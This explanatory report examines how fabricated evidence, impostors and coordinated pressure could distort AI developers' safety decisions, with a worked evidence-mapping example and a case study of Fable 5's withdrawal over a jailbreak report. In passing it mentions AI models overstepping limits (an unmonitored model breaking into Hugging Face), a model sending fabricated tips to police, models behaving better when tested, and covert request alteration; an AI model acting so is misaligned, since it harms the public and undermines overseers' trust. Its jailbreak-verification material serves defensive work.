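# Protecting AI Developers' Safety Decisions from Deception Campaigns

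## What a deception campaign against an AI safety decision is

A *safety decision* is a judgment that a developer of advanced AI makes about how dangerous a model is, or a choice about the model's safeguards, training, release, restriction or withdrawal. Several developers publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Their staff gather evidence to find out which rules apply. A *deception campaign* is a planned effort to change a decision by leading the people who make it to believe something false.

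Suppose a developer has trained a model and wants to release it. Under its framework, a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon needs much stronger safeguards than an ordinary one. Staff begin with a *capability assessment*, which uses tests to judge what harmful things the model could do or help someone do. The test in this case has 200 questions on laboratory planning. The danger threshold is 120 correct answers, and the model gets 96. Another team then checks the safeguards by looking for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. The team finds two, and engineers patch them so that neither works any longer. A senior executive receives a summary, asks some questions and approves the release.

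The executive has not seen the model answer any questions and relies on a score, a short account of the jailbreaks and the word of the people who did the work, perhaps along with an outside study or a call from an official. Anyone who can insert false information into that material can influence the release without touching the model. The closer the model is to the threshold, the less an attacker has to falsify. In this example, altering 24 answers would move the model over the threshold; if it had scored 20, the attacker would need to alter 100. Real frameworks use several kinds of test and a good deal of judgment, so nobody can measure the margin this exactly, but a close decision is still easier to change.

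Commercial pressure complicates genuine safety decisions. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that it must "balance safety considerations against commercial objectives, competitive pressures, and stakeholder expectations", as Johnson (2026) reported in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*. The company offered no assurance that it would "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction". Some safety decisions concern training rather than release. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model, to improve its security and alignment. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough had begun to circulate the day before,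 but Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, found no indication of a link. Meanwhile, critics were accusing the company of using safety to protect its competitive position. Developers make such decisions amid rumours and accusations, most of which probably come from people who believe what they are saying.

### Routes of attack

An attacker can falsify the evidence, the identity of whoever brings it, or the apparent number of people demanding action.

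Fabricated evidence is any record that someone has made or altered to support a false conclusion, such as a doctored test log, an invented study, or a transcript in which a model seems to explain a forbidden procedure. Some of its details may be true. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a pro-Russia operation that promoted an Israel-based think tank with misattributed academic research, using real researchers' names. The same tactic could make a fake study of a model's dangers more convincing, since a reviewer who looked up the author would find a real scientist. *Provenance*, the record of where evidence came from and who has handled it, helps to expose fabrications. So does *replication*, which means repeating a test independently to see whether the reported result appears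 again.

An *impostor* is a person using a false identity or a false role, as an employee, applicant, official, journalist or informant. Software can now do this too. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded from the email and the site's exposed code that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through a detection tool, which classified only three as human-written. Johnston also traced a chain of business ties from the site to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend without limit) backed by OpenAI's president. That link is circumstantial, since it relies on a public relations firm's client list and some shared posts.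 Both OpenAI and the super PAC distanced themselves from the site, which had almost no readers, according to *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (Plagiarism Today, 2026).

Calvin is a critic of the industry and makes no safety decisions. But a safety researcher at a developer could receive the same email, and the answers would help an attacker learn which evidence the company trusts. An impostor who gets hired is a more serious problem. This is one form of what security staff call *insider threat*, the risk that someone with authorised access uses it, knowingly or not, to do harm. An honest engineer who unknowingly forwards a forged file to the release committee helps the attacker as much as an impostor who forwards it on purpose.

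*Coordinated pressure* is the sending of organised messages to influence a decision. It becomes deceptive when the senders hide who they are or how few they are, even if the content is accurate. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans worried about the effect of data centres on electricity bills. The accounts linked to legitimate news stories, so checking the stories would not have exposed the deception.

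These routes are easy to combine. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user who had described a long-running effort, tied to Chinese law enforcement, to silence the government's critics. It involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its tactics included forging documents and impersonating US officials. The targets were dissidents and other critics, so the case is evidence that a state can organise such a campaign, but not that any state has aimed one at a developer's release process. In a campaign against a release process, staff might receive a forged transcript from a supposed government scientist while hundreds of accounts post that the model is dangerous. Each signal would seem to staff to confirm the others, even though they all came from the same source.

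### What the attacker may want

A *false alarm* happens when a developer mistakenly treats a safe model as dangerous or an adequate safeguard as inadequate. In the example above, an attacker might push the score past 120 or persuade the safeguards team that a patched jailbreak still works. The developer then holds back a model it could have released, or adds restrictions that hinder legitimate users.

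*False reassurance* is the opposite error, in which the developer treats a dangerous model or weak safeguard as safe. Someone might delete damning results, so that a model that scored 130 is reported to the executive as scoring 96. Or an attacker might discredit a true warning, for instance by sending so many fake ones that staff stop reading warnings.

These two errors probably require different kinds of access. Anyone can attempt a false alarm, because anyone can report a danger and a developer that takes safety seriously has to listen. Persuading a developer that its model is safe generally requires reaching the tests or the people who run them, although outsiders can also discredit a true warning. A developer can usually reverse its response to a false alarm, though it loses time and revenue, but it may not be able to undo the harm from a dangerous model. This is especially true if it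 has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run.

Some attackers only need to delay a decision past a certain date, which they can do without leading anyone to a wrong conclusion. A forged report that takes three weeks to disprove can delay the decision by three weeks even if staff handle it perfectly. The natural response to doubtful evidence is a *holding measure*, a limited, reversible restriction that applies while staff check the evidence. This measure may be the right choice and still give the attacker everything the forgery was meant to achieve. Delay can also help those who want to keep a dangerous model in use, because a model that is already in use stays in use while staff argue over whether the report against it is genuine.

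### Who could gain

Rival firms have the clearest motive, because when one company's model leaves the market, its customers need another. After the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might drift to domestic suppliers, and that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear that a similar government order would cost it billions in revenue.

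A state may want to slow another country's AI industry by convincing a developer that a safe model is dangerous. It may also want a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe, because that model would be easier to get at than a restricted one. Johnson reported that Anthropic expects foreign governments to try harder to get at its newest models as their hacking abilities improve.

Investors have very large sums at stake. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Someone who has bet on the share price falling would profit from a false alarm, while a shareholder would profit from false reassurance. People can also bet on model release dates in prediction markets. Four accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI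 released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and the accounts would have lost their bets if the release had been delayed past the 13th. *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (Drew) reported suspicions that such traders had private information.

OpenAI has fired an employee who allegedly used confidential information in prediction-market bets, Gizmodo reported in *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events, according to a WIRED article quoted by Slashdot in *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. These people are suspected of exploiting true information, but a trader who bets that an event will be delayed also has a reason to cause the delay.

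Well-funded groups are pushing AI policy in opposing directions, though their funding is not evidence of deceit. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, ended the second quarter of 2026 with $31.5 million in hand, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). On the other side, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants urging institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

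Employees may own shares, expect a promotion when a model ships, or believe that it should never ship. They may also act on someone else's behalf. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff.

| Who | Gain from a false alarm | Gain from false reassurance | Gain from delay |
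|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firms | Customers of the restricted model | A competitor's public failure | Time to catch up or release first |
| States | A weaker foreign industry | Easier access to a dangerous model | Time for domestic firms |
| Investors and traders | Profit on bets against the developer | A higher price for shares they hold | Profit on bets about release dates |
| Groups wanting lighter regulation | An example of excessive caution | Fewer restrictions | More time before a restriction takes effect |
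| Groups wanting tighter regulation | Support for new rules | Little, unless a later failure helps their case | A slower pace of development |
| Employees | A halt to work they oppose, or revenge | Bonuses, share value, promotion | Time to hide a mistake or win a bet |

Almost every cell in the table contains a possible motive, so motive alone cannot identify an attacker. It also cannot establish whether a report is true, because a rival can find a real flaw in a model.

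### What falls outside the term

A deception campaign requires a falsehood and someone who intends it to mislead. That intent is missing from honest errors, such as when a tester mislabels a file or a researcher mistakes a model's confident nonsense for dangerous knowledge. False evidence can also appear without any human intending it. During an internal test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police made-up information about an unsolved murder (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test*, 2026). AI systems can also mislead their own developers, for example by behaving better when they detect a test, but that is a separate problem.

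Open lobbying is an attempt to influence by people who admit to it. Uljan Sharka, who runs a European AI company, has publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Sharka has an obvious commercial interest, but listeners can allow for it because he made the accusation under his own name. Influence is harder to classify when the audience cannot see who paid for it. The newsletter Obsolete quotes a WIRED report on marketing agencies that offered influencers $5,000 a video to amplify a pro-industry group's message about China. Such videos are advertising if they are clearly labeled, but without a label viewers take a purchased opinion for a sincere one, and the campaign starts to meet the definition of deceptive pressure.

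Sincere protest can be organised, hostile and timed to hurt. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and other signatories published a statement against the company, which the Center announced under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center, put the number of signatories above 1,000. The signatories were open about their aim. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) describes employees pressing their own companies too. Anthropic warned investors that its safety stance could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026), and such backlash may be entirely sincere.

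Leaking a genuine test result is not deceptive, even if the leak breaks a contract or the leaker wants to do damage. The leak becomes deceptive if the leaker changes the date or removes the page with the follow-up test.

Developers have a practical reason to keep these categories apart, because a developer that too readily treats critics as attackers can falsely reassure itself without any attacker's help. In June 2026, users protested that Fable 5 covertly altered requests related to building new AI models. Wright recounts that Anthropic had described the practice in its own documentation, and that it apologised and made the refusals visible. Staff would have been wrong to dismiss the protests as a hostile campaign.

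### How much direct evidence exists

A limited search of public reporting up to early December 2026 found no case in which a fabricated campaign was shown to have changed an AI developer's safety decision. AI companies do report attempts at related kinds of deception. As Constantin noted, Anthropic says that people seeking jobs "under false identities" have targeted it, and OpenAI has published several accounts of hostile influence operations.

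The closest of these appears in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). From late 2025, fake accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI judged that the accounts probably belonged to a Chinese-linked network, based on behaviour such as reposting one another, but did not establish who ran them. Most posts drew little or no engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that any genuine account with a large following had repeated the claim. No safety decision was at stake, and OpenAI was investigating a campaign against itself.

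OpenAI compares the episode with earlier campaigns against rare-earth mining companies. In 2022 a pro-China network used fake accounts to attack Lynas Rare Earths over its planned processing plant in Texas, and later targeted two other firms that had announced North American projects. The comparison supports the idea that a state will target a private company in an industry it cares about. It is a weaker guide to methods, because those campaigns targeted companies' public reputations, while a capability assessment happens mostly out of public view.

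The lack of a documented case is hard to interpret. A successful deception would leave behind a decision that looked ordinary, and a company that discovered one might well keep quiet. But such campaigns may also be rare, since lobbying and advertising are legal and carry less risk. Deceptions in espionage, regulation, aviation, finance and open-source software are better documented. They can show how people who rely on reported evidence come to believe something false, but not how often this happens to AI developers.

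## Mapping the evidence behind each safety decision

A developer that wants to protect its safety decisions first needs to know what evidence they depend on. Attackers can learn much of this too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework describing what staff test and how the results lead to a decision.

### How three frameworks turn evidence into decisions

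Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, dating from April 15, 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because its models were nearing or reaching critical thresholds in a document mostly written in 2023. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1.

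| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can make exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts and staff reviewers, usually with outside feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The same officer interprets the policy; the board approves changes to it |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive or delegate can decide without the panel |
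| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, and external ones where needed | An "appropriate governance function", which the company does not name | The same body can allow small, low-risk releases without a full capability assessment |

OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow. The company tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. For each, it sets a "High" threshold, at which a model would significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it would create a new kind of danger. Before a release, staff decide which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, then run automated tests. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. A Safeguards Report describes how each harm could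 happen and how well the safeguards prevent it. The group then makes its recommendation.

This can happen quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, reports that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was then preparing. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It tightened its monitoring of Astra in August, while the question was still open. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reports that after further tests the company judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Tightening the monitoring early was prudent, but it also means that an attacker can cause a false alarm just by creating doubt.

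A false alarm at this level would delay training and use up computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to Astra and to a second problem, in which another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

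The break-in illustrates the opposite error, although no attacker had deceived the company. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Staff had used a judgment about capability to decide where monitoring was necessary, so a forged test result that led them to underestimate a model could also remove that safeguard.

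Anthropic relies less on fixed scores and more on a written argument. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering its models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards and how well they work, and anything else that affects the level of risk. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so a forger would have to deceive more people.

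A written argument can include evidence that is hard to verify. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out the threshold for models that automate AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When staff opinion is part of the evidence, an attacker can influence it by misleading staff, without altering test logs.

Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a level of ability that could lead to severe harm. It sets alert thresholds below that level, which may reflect expert opinion as well as test results. Before public release, a model that reaches the level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section "thin" and criticised the company's reliance on internal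 judgment. Leaving the decision-makers unnamed may make them slightly harder to target, but employees need to know who they are, or an impostor could claim the authority to approve an exception.

The frameworks give little guidance on handling evidence faked by people. OpenAI comes closest by committing to "validate the information being received" if evidence suggests that its safeguards are failing. Anthropic recommends considering whether "much of the key evidence is suspect", but it is referring to manipulation by AI systems.

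### Drawing the map

The published rules list the official inputs, but a real decision also depends on phone calls, news stories and a colleague's confidence. Staff can record all of these in one table for each decision:

1. Write the decision as a question with a date and a list of possible answers. "Is the model safe?" is too vague. "Do we release it on March 1, and with which safeguards?" will do.
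2. Start from the summary that the decision-maker will read and work backwards. List every claim that could change the answer if it were false, including claims that reached the decision-maker in conversation.
3. Record each input's provenance, including everyone who has handled it.
4. Estimate the cheapest way to fake it, in time, money and access. Do this separately for an outsider and an employee, because a test log may be almost impossible for one to alter and trivial for the other.
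5. Look for a second source, and check that a single falsehood could not have reached both. Two news articles that quote the same leaked document are one source.
6. Suppose the input is wrong in each direction, and write down what the false alarm and the false reassurance would cost.

Staff then need to choose which inputs to protect first. They can start by changing one input at a time and checking whether the decision changes. If it does not, that input can wait, although an attacker might still change the decision by faking it along with others. Among the inputs that do change the decision, the priority is any that an attacker can easily fake and staff cannot check before the deadline. If two are equally exposed, the one that could cause the worse error comes first.

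Multiplying an input's scores for ease of faking, difficulty of checking and harm hides what kind of protection the input needs. With each scored from 1 to 5, a forged email might get 5 × 1 × 4 and a corrupted laboratory trial 1 × 5 × 4, so both come to 20. But staff can deal with the email by running a quick test, while the trial needs protection from the day it starts.

The map also needs a date because the rules change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. OpenAI has a second document for its legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a single release may have to satisfy two sets of rules.

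### A worked example

The model in the opening example scored 96 against a danger threshold of 120. The developer wants to release it on March 1, ten days from now, and plans to check the identity of anyone who asks for detailed laboratory help. Some executives would like to drop these checks because the checks drive customers away. The developer's framework allows lighter safeguards if a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. The chief executive receives six inputs.

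| Input and source | Cheapest way to fake it | Second source by March 1? | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score of 96, from the evaluation team | One of five people with access edits the results | Yes: another team repeats the test in a day | Weeks of delay and extra safeguards | The public gets a model that can help build a weapon |
| Trial of novices working with and without the model, from a contractor | Someone at the contractor alters the records | No: a repeat takes two months | Two months of delay | The same as for the test score |
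| Report of two jailbreaks, both patched, from the safeguards team | A tester leaves out a third jailbreak | Partly: outside testers have a week to look | Engineers rebuild a safeguard that works | A jailbreak works on release day |
| Email saying a patched jailbreak still works, from a stranger | An afternoon with an image editor | Yes: staff try the technique in an hour | An hour, or weeks if nobody tries it | Staff dismiss a true warning |
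| Claim that a rival is about to release an equally capable model without identity checks, from a leaked slide | An hour making the slide | No: the rival's model is unreleased | The developer adds checks it does not need | The developer drops checks it needs |
| Phone call asking for a delay, from a government official | An hour preparing a false identity | Partly: staff can call the agency, but the evidence is secret | Weeks of delay | Staff ignore a real official |

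The developer should protect against a faked slide first. The slide is easier to fake than the email, and nobody can verify it in ten days. A false slide could also lead the developer to remove the identity checks even if every other input were accurate. The email is also among the easiest inputs to fake, but it is less urgent because staff can verify it in a morning.

The developer can protect itself with little effort by adopting a written rule that it won't weaken a safeguard because of an unconfirmed claim about a rival. Under this rule, it releases the model on March 1 with identity checks and can reconsider them once it has tested the rival's model. It may lose some customers in the meantime.

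The test score comes next. Only five people have the access needed to fake it, but the possible harm is far greater and repeating the test takes a day. The contractor's trial is harder to check because repeating it would miss the deadline. Staff can still ask for the original records and speak to some of the participants, which would catch a crude forgery but perhaps not a careful one. If the release were three months away, they could repeat the trial, so a tight schedule helps an attacker.

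This order is a judgment about one invented company. If fifty people could edit the test results, the score might well come first.

### Why claims about rivals matter

All three real frameworks allow evidence about competitors to affect a developer's safeguards or its willingness to delay. Anthropic makes a serious argument for this, which is that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. But allowing this evidence also means that a false claim about one company can change another's decision.

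OpenAI has the strictest wording. It may reduce its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical ability without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. But its ordinary assessments require less proof. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models and "any public evidence of the safeguards applied" to them. A fake study of a rival's model could count as public evidence unless someone checked it.

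When assessing misuse risks, Google DeepMind may consider the abilities and protections of "other publicly available models". It reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This comparison is much easier to check because it covers only public models. The company may also consider its security against the theft of a model's weights acceptable if it matches the security other firms apply to similar models. That is harder to verify because firms have good reason to keep their security arrangements private.

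Anthropic's commitments involve predicting what rivals will do. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that "no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore end the delay by bluffing about its own progress. Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it promises to match or exceed their protections. An attacker would only need to cast doubt on one competitor to remove this obligation.

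Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited", and it remains free to pause for other reasons. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. This extra check would help if they questioned the evidence about competitors, but less so if they relied on the same false report as the chief executive.

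### The bomber gap

The United States made an expensive mistake about Soviet military strength in 1955. At an air display in Moscow that July, American observers counted 28 new Soviet long-range bombers, which NATO called Bisons. By the usual account there were only 18. Ten flew past, circled out of sight, and returned with eight more.

By 1956, American analysts were projecting that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The display may have mattered less than the story suggests, since the projection also depended on guesses about how fast Soviet factories could build the aircraft. Still, fear of a "bomber gap" led Congress in 1956 to give the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

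The correction came from a source the Soviet government did not control. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union. Their photographs of nine bomber bases in the west of the country showed no Bisons, although Air Force intelligence believed that nearly 100 existed. The aircraft could have been elsewhere, but as more evidence came in, the estimates fell, and in 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

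The display would have stood out on a map of the kind described above, because it was easy to fake, the analysts had no good second source for it, and it supported a very expensive decision. The Air Force also stood to gain from a larger threat, much as a team that wants to release its model stands to gain from a report that a competitor is ahead. The comparison is less helpful on how to check such a claim. Analysts can count bombers in photographs of runways, but a finished model is a set of files, and a photograph of the building that houses it would not show what it can do.

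### Checking a rival's claim

If a rival has released its model, the simplest check is to test it. Staff can buy access through an ordinary account, run the tests they use on their own model, and try the same jailbreaks on both. This gives direct evidence about the rival's safeguards but may understate the model's ability, because a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have answered. OpenAI avoids this problem with its own models by testing versions that almost never refuse. It cannot do the same with a competitor's model unless it has the weights. Even for its own models, it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on their ability.

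Governments also test models, and they may get access that a competitor would not. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so others could repeat the tests.

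Estimates of how much computing a company could have done can put a limit on its claims about a model that nobody outside the company has used. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run. With 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, a company could carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If it claims to have used ten times as many in that period, either it had chips that outsiders didn't know about or the claim is false. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from purchases, electricity supply and satellite images of data centres. The method gives only a rough idea of a model's ability, because a better training technique can produce a stronger model with the same computing power. It also gives no information about safeguards.

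Unreleased models are therefore the hardest to check. The rival chooses which demonstrations to show and which scores to publish. It may exaggerate its progress to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Even an honest rival can be wrong, since the Hugging Face break-in showed that a developer can misjudge its own model. One of the rival's employees might offer better information, but someone planting a false story could pose as an employee.

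Even a claim about how a rival is organised can be hard to settle. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The article appeared on August 17 and OpenAI's response was added the next day, so anyone who saved the first version would have missed the denial. Both accounts could be partly true, for example if some staff had moved while a smaller team kept the name.

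A competitor deciding whether OpenAI still had strong protections should mark this claim as disputed and look for evidence of the safety work itself. OpenAI's September announcement about Astra suggests that someone was still applying the thresholds, but it came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, introduces a pilot that may provide more independent evidence. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The arrangements include discussions with employees and disclosure of conflicts of interest. OpenAI still controls access, so a competitor would want to know what the assessors asked to see and whether the company refused.

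## Checking reports that a model is dangerous or its safeguards are broken

A developer can check a claim about its own model far more easily than one about a rival's, because its staff can run the model and try the reported technique themselves. But they need time to do it. In June 2026, Anthropic's newest public model went offline for nearly three weeks after a report from Amazon, and the company had almost no time to argue beforehand.

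### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had extensive safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers from the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

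On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Early on Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain, according to a source at Anthropic.

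The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled models over findings like this, no developer could release anything new.

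A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon may well have deserved that trust, but a credible source can still misjudge how serious a flaw is.

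Several outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives had signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of models that write secure code.

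Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Its central defence, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its model back, so the result would be more convincing if someone else repeated it. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong, but those tests don't show whether weaker models could match Amazon's result.

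Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that looks for dangerous requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. More than 100 American companies and agencies had already regained access to Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

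Nothing shows that Amazon's report was deceptive. Anthropic accepted that the technique worked, and the two sides disagreed about how much it mattered. But the speed of the withdrawal is worrying, because a dishonest report might have had the same effect before anyone could test it. The number of callers may also have made the evidence look stronger than it was. CNAS says researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, some of the callers may have been repeating the same finding.

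### Working through a report

Suppose a stranger emails a developer a prompt and a transcript, claiming that the prompt makes the developer's model find a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software and write code to exploit it. Staff need to check whether the jailbreak works, whether the code works, and whether the model gave the stranger anything that other tools could not.

When a stranger emails a report, staff should first save the email exactly as it arrived, then record the prompts, the answers, the model version, the settings and the time. Developers keep adjusting their classifiers, so a prompt that worked one day may fail the next even if the sender was honest. Staff should also ask how many attempts the sender made, because the transcript might show the one success in a hundred. If the developer keeps users' conversations, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5, staff can look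 for the original, and this may expose a forged transcript before anyone has to examine the document itself. But a missing record doesn't prove forgery, since the sender might have reached the model through another company's service.

A colleague who has no stake in the report can then try to reproduce the result on the same version of the model. A few failures are weak evidence against the report, because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. If a jailbreak works on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of missing it in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it works 5% of the time, staff who make 20 attempts have a 36% chance of missing it, and they would need 59 attempts to bring that below 5%. In the hospital case, the prompt works on 14 of 20 attempts, so the jailbreak is real.

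Next, staff give the same task to weaker models that the public can already use. The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same software and the same amount of help. If someone tells the weaker models which file contains the flaw, they may find it easily, which would make the report look trivial. Staff should also check whether the flaw was public before the weaker models' training ended. If it was, those models might be recalling the flaw instead of discovering it.

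Even a fair comparison covers only the task in the report. A jailbreak that produces something harmless might produce something worse if a more skilled person used it, so staff should try it on harder tasks too. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had not exposed any of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart. That conclusion matters more than the tests on Haiku, which show only that one demonstration was easy to produce.

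A subject expert then judges whether the output would work. For software, the expert can run the code on an isolated copy of the program. Nobody can safely do the equivalent with a weapon recipe, so in biology or chemistry the developer relies more on the expert's opinion. Staff can make that opinion more reliable by hiding where the answer came from and mixing it with others they know to be useless or dangerous, so they can discount the opinion of an expert who calls everything dangerous.

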